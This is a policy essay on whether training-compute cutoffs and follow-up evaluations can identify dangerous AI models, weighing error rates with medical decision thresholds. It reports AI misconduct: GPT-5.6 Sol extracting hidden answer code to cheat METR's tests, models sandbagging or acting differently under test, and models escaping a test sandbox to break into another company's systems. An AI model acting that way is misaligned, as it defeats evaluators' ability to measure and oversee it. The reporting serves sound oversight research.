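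The relationship also seems to be weaker among large models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) relates training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions from many subjects, after allowing for release date and developer. Among models from major developers, the slope is 1.096 in the lower half of the compute range and 0.467 in the upper half. A cutoff meant for the largest models may therefore fall in the range where compute predicts scores least well. The samples are probably small, though, because the estimated advantage of individual developers differs widely between the two halves. At equal compute, DeepSeek does much worse than the baseline developer in the lower half and much better in the upper half.

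How well compute predicts a model's score also depends on the test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that frontier models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rise clearly with compute, but their scores on two sets of competition maths problems do not. Reinforcement learning may explain the difference, since it works best where a computer can check the answer. If so, compute may be a better guide to a model's knowledge of biology than to its skill at hacking, where success is also easy to check, but nobody seems to have tested this.

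Erben and colleagues conclude that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, because developers now rely more on other ways of improving a model. They infer this from how training has changed and do not compare correlations from before and after the change. Their conclusion covers only pre-training compute. The link may have weakened less for total training compute, which the AI Act counts.

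### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the best-known case of a newer model that probably used less training compute than its predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-4.5 very likely used more, because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model for GPT-5. The exact figures are uncertain.

GPT-4.5 may even have been worse at some tasks than smaller models of its time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. This is one outsider's view, but it conflicts with Transformer's own defence of compute cutoffs, which argued that the leading language models had "consistently been those trained with the most compute".

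The reversal complicates ranking models by compute, but it doesn't necessarily cause a screening error. A comment in the forum discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* implies that GPT-4.5 took roughly 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If GPT-5 had used a tenth of that, it would still have been above the European cutoff. A cutoff of 10^26 FLOP, however, would have flagged GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

### Open-weight models near the cutoff

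Developers of open-weight models publish more, so outsiders can estimate compute for some of these models. The estimates below use the 6 × P × D rule, counting only the parameters each model uses per token, and leave out post-training. The last column relies mainly on *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026.

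| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Side of 10^25 | Distance behind the frontier |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (2025) | 37 billion | 15 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Perhaps 6–10 months |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 30 billion | 15 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | Below | Perhaps 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | Below | Further than V4-Pro |
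| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below | 5 months on short cyber tasks, more than 7 on a long one |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 | Below | No independent estimate |

AISI's range of 6 to 10 months is for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI does not name those models, so applying the range to R1-0528 and Kimi K2 is a guess.

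The rule for counting compute can determine whether a model is flagged. V4-Pro's pre-training compute is only 3% below the cutoff, and post-training almost certainly added more than that, so the model would be flagged if all training compute counted but not if only pre-training did. The European rules may count only part of the post-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models and then distilled them into the final one. If the European Commission's exemption for teacher models covers these specialists, much of that compute doesn't count. The estimation method could also determine whether V4-Pro is flagged, since hardware-based and parameter-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average in the 23 cases where Erben and colleagues could compare them.

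V4.1-Flash is much further below the cutoff. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that after pre-training the model was about as good as V4-Pro at knowledge, reasoning and coding, and 5% to 10% better on tests the company had held back. V4.1-Flash needed about 45% as much compute as V4-Pro and came out five months later. That is close to the 2.1-fold saving we would expect over five months if required compute falls sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates.

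DeepSeek also claims that the finished V4.1-Flash matches leading closed models on most benchmarks. The company ran these comparisons itself and has an interest in the result, so they deserve less weight than AISI's tests. It admits that the model still trails on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge. For a regulator worried about biological weapons, that gap may matter more than the benchmarks where the model has caught up.

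### How far behind are they at hacking?

AISI tested V4-Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, because each may have been the best open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out. One set of tests had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking encryption. The tasks ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones for an expert with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

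In the other tests, a model had to attack simulated networks without human help. One of these tests, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new.

AISI concludes that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. V4-Pro's result on the long attack suggests a larger gap, but AISI considers tests of this kind weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. AISI also made little effort to get the open models' best performance, so it may slightly underestimate them. The simulated networks had no active defenders, and the results don't extend to biology or other dangerous skills.

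It is harder to tell whether GLM-5.2 is above the European compute cutoff. Its predecessor, GLM-5, uses 40 billion parameters per token, according to *GLM-5* (2026). If GLM-5.2 uses the same number, it reaches the cutoff at about 42 trillion training tokens. V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens and V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, so GLM-5.2 could be on either side of the cutoff.

A third Chinese model, Kimi K3, is probably above the cutoff. It uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), so it would cross the cutoff if trained on 16 trillion tokens. If it was trained on as many tokens as V4-Pro, its compute would be about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American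 models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

So the open model that probably used the most compute is also the best of the three at hacking, as the compute screen assumes. V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 may have used similar amounts, so compute is a poor guide to which of them is better. Comparing them with the closed models would be more informative, but requires the closed models' compute figures. If Opus 4.5 took about twice as much compute as V4-Pro, the five-month gap on short tasks matches the sixfold yearly trend. If it took ten times as much, V4-Pro did far better than the trend predicts.

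AISI's sample can't provide an estimate of sensitivity either, because AISI chose models that looked unusually capable. The results therefore don't show how common such models are below the cutoff. They do suggest that a model at or just below the cutoff can come within half a year of the frontier on one dangerous skill.

### Three target conditions

Whether that counts as an error depends on the target condition. A regulator might want to find frontier models, meaning those that match the best of their time. It might also include models that are slightly behind, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) does by using "frontier" for general-purpose models no more than a year behind the state of the art. Or it might fix a level of capability, such as Opus 4.5's performance on AISI's short tasks, and look for every model that reaches it.

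Suppose the regulator counts only pre-training compute, so V4-Pro stays below 10^25. If the target is the frontier, the screen correctly excludes V4-Pro, because better models were available when it came out. If the target includes models up to a year behind the frontier, V4-Pro is a miss, at least for short cyber tasks. It is also a miss if the target is Opus 4.5's level. Assuming K3 is above the cutoff, it is a false alarm if the target is the frontier and a correct detection if the target includes models up to a year behind.

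Older models cause another kind of false alarm. Erben and colleagues put the training compute of Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the figure for V4-Pro, and the 10^25 cutoff will keep flagging models of this size long after better ones have replaced them. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the cutoff to 10^26, partly because they think the current one captures too many models from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk. But a cutoff of 10^26 would miss every open-weight model from 2025 and 2026 discussed here. Even K3 would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it.

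Invented figures for the population of 1,000 models, 65 of them above the cutoff, show how much the error rates can change:

| Target condition | Models that meet it | Number above the cutoff | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| At the frontier | 10 | 10 | 100% | 94% | 15% |
| Within a year of it | 40 | 30 | 75% | 96% | 46% |
| Fixed level, three years after a model first reached it | 150 | 60 | 40% | 99% | 92% |

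The screen seems excellent at finding frontier models, although most of the models it flags are not at the frontier. Once a capability has had three years to spread, almost every flagged model has it, but the screen does not flag more than half of the models with that capability.

The second row is probably the hardest to estimate for real models, because many open-weight models are close to the one-year limit. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites external data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones in general capability. In *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, Epoch AI expects any frontier capability to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. If both are right, most leading open-weight models meet the second condition, and the screen's sensitivity depends heavily on how many of them were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP.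 All five models in the earlier table were below that threshold, at least before post-training.

### Hooker's objection

The best-known critique of compute cutoffs, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), appeared in July 2024, before most of this evidence existed. Hooker called the existing cutoffs "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, as better data and training methods make small models more capable. She also argued that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can know whether a cutoff is in the right place.

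Her examples compare models by size, which is not the same as training compute. They include Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion parameters but does worse than Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion. She also found a growing number of large models on a public leaderboard that scored below the best small one. But a small model can take more compute to train than a large one. Training 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, more than training 176 billion parameters on half a trillion tokens. Her examples also don't show a model below the cutoff beating one above it.

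Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker raised relevant problems but that her essay "lacks nuance" about what cutoffs are for. They accept that a cutoff will flag some harmless models and miss some risky ones, but they think an initial filter can tolerate such errors. Hooker would use an index of several performance measures instead of compute alone, but nobody can measure a model's performance before training it. Heim and Koessler also expect the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually.

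Part of the disagreement is about what the screen should detect. Hooker points out that larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, and that these problems appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. A compute screen has very low sensitivity for such harms, but Heim and Koessler want to use it to find models that could cause large-scale harm.

Later evidence favours Hooker's view that the relationship is changing. Heim co-wrote the Joint Research Centre study that found a weaker link. If DeepSeek's figures are right, V4.1-Flash is also a better example than hers, because it matches an earlier model with less than half the training compute. Hooker also warned that a count of training operations leaves out improvements made when a model runs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) likewise argued that extra inference compute could make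 a model below a cutoff as powerful as those above it.

The evidence on prediction is more mixed. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy rises predictably with training compute, which counts against Hooker's claim that such forecasts are unreliable. But a developer forecasting its own next model has an easier task than a regulator comparing models from many companies that use different methods. And the flat results for competition maths suggest that Hooker was right about at least some individual skills.

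Heim and Koessler's view that compute works as an initial filter has held up better than the claim that the leading model is always the largest. AISI reports that the most capable models in its cyber evaluations have always been closed, and the companies that make them do some of the largest training runs. Outsiders know of no model at the very frontier that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train, although they would have trouble finding out if one existed. Nobody has published error rates for any rival filter, so it is not known whether another measure available before training would do better.

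Hooker's complaint that lawmakers never justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 still holds. A year later, Erben and colleagues could say only that the European figure was "likely" meant to capture the most advanced models at the time of drafting, and that it is unclear where the best cutoff would be.

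## What errors does the second-stage evaluation add?

The worked examples so far used made-up figures of 90% for the second-stage evaluation's sensitivity and specificity. Nobody seems to have measured either figure for a real evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Recent cases suggest that testers can miss a capability, overrate one, or finish without a usable result.

### What testers do

Question sets are the quickest method. The model answers questions on virology, for example, and testers compare its score with human experts' scores. In expert probing, often called red-teaming, specialists question the model freely and look for dangerous help that a fixed set of questions would not reveal. In agent tasks, testers give the model tools and a goal. AISI's testers, for example, asked models to attack simulated networks.

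The slowest method measures how much a model helps people. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes "threat simulations" in which novices attempt the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it. The difference between the two groups' success rates is the model's contribution, which researchers call uplift.

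Uplift depends on who uses the model. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that testers should specify the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has and which obstacle the model removes. A model that designs good experiments may be valuable to someone who runs a laboratory but useless to someone without one. Testers who study only novices could therefore clear a model that is dangerous when experts use it.

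### Capabilities that testers fail to find

If a model completes a dangerous task, testers know it has the capability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the testers may have used a poor prompt. Heim and Koessler point out that slight changes in a prompt can greatly change a model's output, and that the absence of a capability is hard to prove. They therefore expect a potentially large number of false negatives.

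Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Testers who try 50 times have a 36% chance of never seeing a success, while an attacker who tries 1,000 times will almost certainly get one. After n failures in a row, testers can say with 95% confidence only that the success rate is below about 3/n, or 6% after 50 attempts. That limit applies only to the prompts and tools they used, and an attacker with a better method could succeed more often.

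How well testers can draw out a model's capabilities, which they call elicitation, depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several levels of access. Testers with black-box access can only send prompts and read the output, so they may mistake a refusal for an inability unless the developer also provides a version without refusal training. Testers who can fine-tune the model get a more reliable estimate of the most it can do. Anyone, including an attacker, can fine-tune an open-weight model without permission.

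Too little time can also cause errors. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. External testers had one week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and one week to test Sonnet 4.5. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some testers now get days instead of the weeks they used to get, and that they often share one connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit.

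A test can also be too easy. If every leading model scores 95%, the scores don't show which of them could do much harder tasks. Harder tests are expensive to build. One testing company told Axios that a harder version of a popular hacking test would require buying unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

Some models behave differently when they recognise a test, and a model may do badly on purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the Code of Practice requires signatories to use elicitation methods that minimise both this kind of deception and ordinary under-elicitation. These methods reduce the problem, but testers can't tell how much remains.

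### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performs long software tasks. Its usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

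The model often broke the rules of the test. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR counts this as cheating and detected it more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
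|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

When the model cheats on some tasks, counting those attempts as failures probably gives too low a figure, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives credit for software work the model didn't do, although breaking into the test is some evidence of hacking skill. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which are the most informative for a model this capable.

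METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but OpenAI, the company under evaluation, supplied the scores, and an informed person would have relied on the trend before any testing. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

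### From test scores to laboratory work

False positives are easiest to see in biology, where a model can do well on computer-based tests without helping anyone in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models did better on computer-based biosecurity tasks than novices with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for producing a virus. A regulator relying on these results might well label the models dangerous.

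In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the advantage carries over to physical work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus often used in gene therapy.

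Of the 77 people who could use language models, 4 completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 who could not (6.6%). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not notice a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write the benchmark questions and use precise technical terms. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

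The trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. This chance, called statistical power, is the trial's sensitivity to an effect of that size. In the invented population, an evaluation with a sensitivity of 36% would find 5.8 of the 16 dangerous models above the cutoff, compared with 14.4 at 90%.

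Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, more people with models than without completed the step. Combining the data from all tasks, they estimated that models raise success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site, which ran the trial, says in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". That seems fair for novices using mid-2025 models. The result provides little evidence about experts, and the models had changed by the time the paper appeared, six months after the last session.

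Even a clear positive result would not mean a proportional increase in risk. In a study described by the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

### When testers can't rule a danger out

Some evaluations are inconclusive. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model needed them, although it had not established that the model did. A two-by-two table of dangerous and harmless models has no place for an inconclusive result, so a regulator needs a rule for handling one.

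An inconclusive result is informative unless dangerous and harmless models produce it equally often. If they did, a flagged model in the invented population would still have a 25% chance of being dangerous, the same as before the evaluation. But dangerous models may well produce inconclusive results more often, because the tests become too easy for highly capable models, which also find ways around the rules. If 30% of dangerous flagged models and 10% of harmless ones had inconclusive results, that would be 4.8 dangerous models and 4.9 harmless ones, so a model with an inconclusive result would have about a 50% chance of being dangerous.

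Recording these results as negative would clear nearly five dangerous models and reward developers for giving testers too little time or access to reach a conclusion. Recording them as positive would double the false alarms, from 4.9 to 9.8, if the evaluation still wrongly labelled 10% of harmless flagged models as dangerous.

A better rule is to keep temporary precautions in place while testing again with a stronger method. The Code of Practice's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) similarly says that signatories will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk. Repeating the same test may not help. For example, METR could have run GPT-5.6 Sol through the same tasks again and still faced the same choice about how to score cheating. If no stronger method exists, the regulator has to decide based on how likely harm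 still is and how severe it could be.

### Money, staff and weeks

Running an existing test is cheap compared with designing a good one. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of running one agent through eight benchmarks at roughly $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that a single pass through one software benchmark costs from several hundred dollars to more than $2,200, depending on the benchmark and the model. Thorough elicitation takes many passes with different prompts and tools. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* suggests that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities could cost millions of dollars a year.

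The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, according to a METR (2026) post on the trial's lessons. LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million and the Virology Capabilities Test cost an estimated $0.4 million, according to the same post, so a trial with people is not necessarily more expensive than a question set. But developers can reuse a question set for every new model. METR says most of a trial's costs are fixed and adding another model is straightforward. However, researchers would need a separate group of participants for each model to tell two models apart. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, $1.9 million is about 27% of the cost of a final training run of 10^25 FLOP and about 3% of the cost of one of 10^26 FLOP.

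Governments also need permanent staff. The think tank IFP estimates that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main evaluator of AI models, has about $15 million and needs at least $84 million a year for all its tasks. Of the $84 million, $13.7 million is for monitoring AI development and running evaluations, which would pay for roughly 39 people at IFP's figure of about $350,000 per technical post.

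How long an evaluation takes depends on how sure the testers want to be. Brundage and colleagues expect a limited audit of one system to take from a few weeks to a few months, and a moderately thorough one to take at least several months. Trials with people can also take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory (2025)*, a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

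An evaluation can also do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped the isolated environment of a hacking test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. CSIS reports that the models obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Testers of such models therefore also have to pay for secure isolation, and Axios quotes a former METR researcher who doubts that isolation can hold a model much smarter than its testers.

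### Nothing to check the evaluation against

In Imperiale and colleagues' study of stool tests, a colonoscopy showed whether each person had cancer. An AI evaluation has no such reference test, because a complete one would require someone to carry out the harm. The laboratory trial comes closest for biology, but it had low statistical power and did not cover obtaining materials or setting up a laboratory.

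Suppose testers evaluate the 65 flagged models and 19 test positive. We would expect about that many if 16 are dangerous and the evaluation has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, or if 24 are dangerous and the evaluation has 80% sensitivity and no false alarms. The regulator can't tell from the count which is true. A second evaluation would show how often the two agree, but both could fail to elicit the same capability.

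Researchers could roughly estimate how often testers miss capabilities by training models to hide a harmless skill and counting how often testers find it. Planted skills may be easier or harder to find than real ones, though. Researchers could also retest old models with newer methods and count the capabilities that the original testers missed.

METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI could catch worse misbehaviour. But if future models misbehave much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, and it says that an ordinary evaluation before release can't rule this out.

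The formulas from medicine still apply to AI models, but the error rates of the second test are guesses. In this respect, AI evaluation is more like the investigations that follow a failed polygraph than like colonoscopy. The National Research Council found no accurate method for those investigations.

### Which stage misses more

In the invented population, the compute screen misses 4 of the 20 dangerous models. The evaluation misses more than 4 of the remaining 16 if its sensitivity is below 75%. At 36%, it misses about 10, and better testing would help more than a better screen. But even a perfect evaluation would catch only 16 of the 20, because it never tests the 4 that the screen missed.

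A compute screen that flags fewer than half of all dangerous models misses more of them than the evaluation does, even if the evaluation detects none of those it tests.

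## How low can the cutoff go if crossing it only triggers an evaluation?

Lowering the cutoff is the simplest way to reduce the number of dangerous models that the compute screen misses. How far a regulator should lower it depends on what happens to a flagged model. If crossing the cutoff triggers only an evaluation, most of the harmless models above it only have to be tested, so the cutoff can be lower than if crossing it brought heavy obligations.

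Doctors face a similar choice with a patient who may be ill. They can do nothing, treat at once, or run a test and treat only if it is positive. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two probabilities of disease that determine which option is best. The doctor should do nothing if the patient's probability is below the lower one, called the testing threshold, and treat without testing if it is above the higher one. A test is worthwhile only between the two, where its result can change the decision.

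### Two thresholds instead of one

Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, given its training compute. B is the gain from imposing obligations on a dangerous model, H is the cost of imposing them on a harmless one, and T is the cost of an evaluation, including any harm it does. Se and Sp are the evaluation's sensitivity and specificity. Compared with leaving the model alone, the other two options are worth:

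Obligations at once = p × B − (1 − p) × H

Evaluation first = p × Se × B − (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) × H − T

Suppose B is 100 and H is 10, in arbitrary units. Without an evaluation, obligations are worthwhile when the first expression is above zero, which requires p to exceed H / (B + H). That is 10 / 110, or 9.1%.

Now suppose that testers can evaluate the model at a cost of 0.5, with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9. The testing threshold is the probability at which evaluating first is worth exactly zero. The action threshold, above which the regulator should impose obligations without an evaluation, is the probability at which the two expressions are equal:

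Testing threshold = ((1 − Sp) × H + T) / ((1 − Sp) × H + Se × B) = 1.5 / 91 = 1.6%

Action threshold = (Sp × H − T) / (Sp × H + (1 − Se) × B) = 8.5 / 19 = 45%

Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give both formulas in this form. The availability of an evaluation replaces the single threshold of 9.1% with one much lower and one much higher. The expected values for four models show why:

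| Probability that the model is dangerous | Leave it alone | Evaluate first | Impose obligations at once |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0 | −0.6 | −8.9 |
| 5% | 0 | 3.1 | −4.5 |
| 25% | 0 | 21.3 | 17.5 |
| 60% | 0 | 53.1 | 56.0 |

If a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, imposing obligations without an evaluation would do more harm than good on average, but evaluating the model is clearly worthwhile. It is better to impose the obligations immediately when the chance is 60%, because the test would miss one dangerous model in ten.

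The testing threshold would stay above zero even if evaluations were free. A positive result raises a probability of 1.1% to 9.1%, which is just enough to justify obligations. Below 1.1%, even a positive result would not justify them, so the regulator has no reason to test the model.

In the population of 1,000 models, the lower cutoff from the earlier example flags 101 more models, 3 of them dangerous. Imposing obligations on all 101 would gain 300 and lose 980. Evaluating them first would gain 270, because testers would find 2.7 of the 3 dangerous models on average, and would lose about 150 to false alarms and testing. The lower cutoff is therefore worth using to trigger evaluations, but not to trigger obligations. Evaluating the remaining 834 models as well, only one of which is dangerous, would gain 90 and lose about 1,250.

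The right cutoff depends on how dangerous the models close to it are, so a regulator who looks at the average for all flagged models could easily get it wrong. At the lower cutoff, 19 of the 166 flagged models are dangerous, or 11%. That is above 9.1%, which makes imposing obligations on every flagged model seem worthwhile, but the gain comes entirely from the 65 models that the higher cutoff already flagged.

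### What moves the thresholds

In medicine, the threshold for testing can be even further below the threshold for treating without a test than in the AI example. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, report thresholds for patients with HIV who may have tuberculosis, based on doctors' choices in hypothetical cases. Without a test, doctors would treat a stable hospital patient only if the probability of tuberculosis exceeded about 80%, but a rapid molecular test is worthwhile from 8%. For an unstable patient, who might die without treatment, the figures are 3.4% and 0.08%. The gaps are so wide partly because the test rarely gives false alarms and the calculation ignores the test's cost.

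A test can cost too much to be worth using at all. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, calculated the highest price at which a rapid malaria test would be worth using in Burkina Faso. Malaria caused about 25% of fevers among adults and older children in the rainy season. Without costs, testing was the best choice when the probability of malaria was between 3% and 61%. With costs included, the highest worthwhile price was €0.64, but the test cost €0.71, so testing was not the best choice at any probability.

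The same limit for the AI example is 7.3. An evaluation is most valuable when p is 9.1%, because the regulator would otherwise have no reason to prefer either obligations or inaction. Böttcher and Felder's formula for its value at that point, before subtracting the cost of the test, is:

Highest worthwhile cost = p × (Se + Sp − 1) × B = 0.091 × 0.8 × 100 = 7.3

Changing one number at a time in the example gives:

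| Version of the example | Impose obligations if no evaluation exists | Testing threshold | Action threshold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 9.1% | 1.6% | 45% |
| Evaluation costs 5 | 9.1% | 6.6% | 21% |
| Evaluation has 36% sensitivity | 9.1% | 4.1% | 12% |
| Obligations on a dangerous model gain 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.17% | 7.8% |

An expensive or insensitive evaluation justifies only a slightly lower cutoff. This is a serious limitation because nobody knows how sensitive real evaluations are, and the laboratory trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which corresponds to a sensitivity of 36%. Higher stakes lower all three thresholds, so a regulator who fears a catastrophe should evaluate more models and be more willing to impose precautions before the results are in.

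A regulator would struggle to supply these numbers. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, consider this the main weakness of Pauker and Kassirer's method, since doctors have to put a figure on every cost and benefit in advance. They suggest starting from the probability of disease, p, and asking how many times worse a missed case would have to be than unnecessary treatment to justify treating, which is (1 − p) / p. If a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, imposing obligations is justified only if a miss would be at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. After a positive result from the invented evaluation, the figure falls to about 5.4. A regulator may be confident that a miss is more than 6 times as bad as a false alarm without being able to say whether it is 49 times as bad.

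Calculating a cutoff can also expose a bias. According to de Rooij and colleagues, calculations suggest treating one common form of tuberculosis when its probability exceeds 2% to 3%, but most doctors say they would wait until it reached 20% to 50%. Doctors may wait because they regard a death caused by unnecessary treatment as worse than one caused by the disease. Regulators may likewise set their cutoffs too high if they feel more responsible for burdening a harmless company than for missing a dangerous model.

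### From probabilities to FLOP

To set a cutoff, the regulator has to translate these probabilities into amounts of compute. Suppose that danger rises in proportion to compute and that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a 9.1% chance of being dangerous. A cutoff that triggered obligations directly would belong at 10^26 FLOP, while one that triggered only an evaluation would belong about 5.5 times lower, at 1.8 × 10^25. Above roughly 4.9 × 10^26, the regulator would impose obligations without waiting for an evaluation.

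The factor of 5.5 depends on how danger rises with compute. If danger rises with the square of compute, the evaluation cutoff should be about 2.3 times lower. If it rises with the square root, the cutoff should be about 30 times lower. No known study has measured this relationship. The argument gives a good reason to set a lower cutoff for evaluations than for obligations, but it doesn't show where either cutoff should be.

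Heim and Koessler reach a similar conclusion without the formulas. They write that, other things being equal, stricter requirements call for a higher cutoff. They also divide the possible cutoffs into three tiers, with these values for 2024:

| Tier | Training compute (FLOP) | Reason to include it |
|---|---:|---|
| Above the frontier | 10^26–10^27 | New models may have unprecedented capabilities that are hard to predict |
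| At the frontier | 10^25–10^26 | Current models may already show warning signs |
| Below the frontier | 10^24–10^25 | A large margin of safety |

In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered the lowest tier a very cautious choice because it was the most likely to burden developers of harmless models. They added that regulators could lower a cutoff by about a factor of ten to allow for future improvements in post-training. The invented example would justify a smaller reduction, because 5.5 is less than the width of one tier.

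The tiers move with the amount of compute used for the largest models. If that amount had kept growing 4.5-fold a year since mid-2024, each tier would now be about 30 times higher, and a cutoff of 10^25 would be below all three. The actual rise is probably smaller, since GPT-5 seems to have used less training compute than GPT-4.5. But while the frontier grows, a fixed cutoff falls relative to it, and the regulator will have more models to evaluate each year.

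### How many models would testers have to evaluate?

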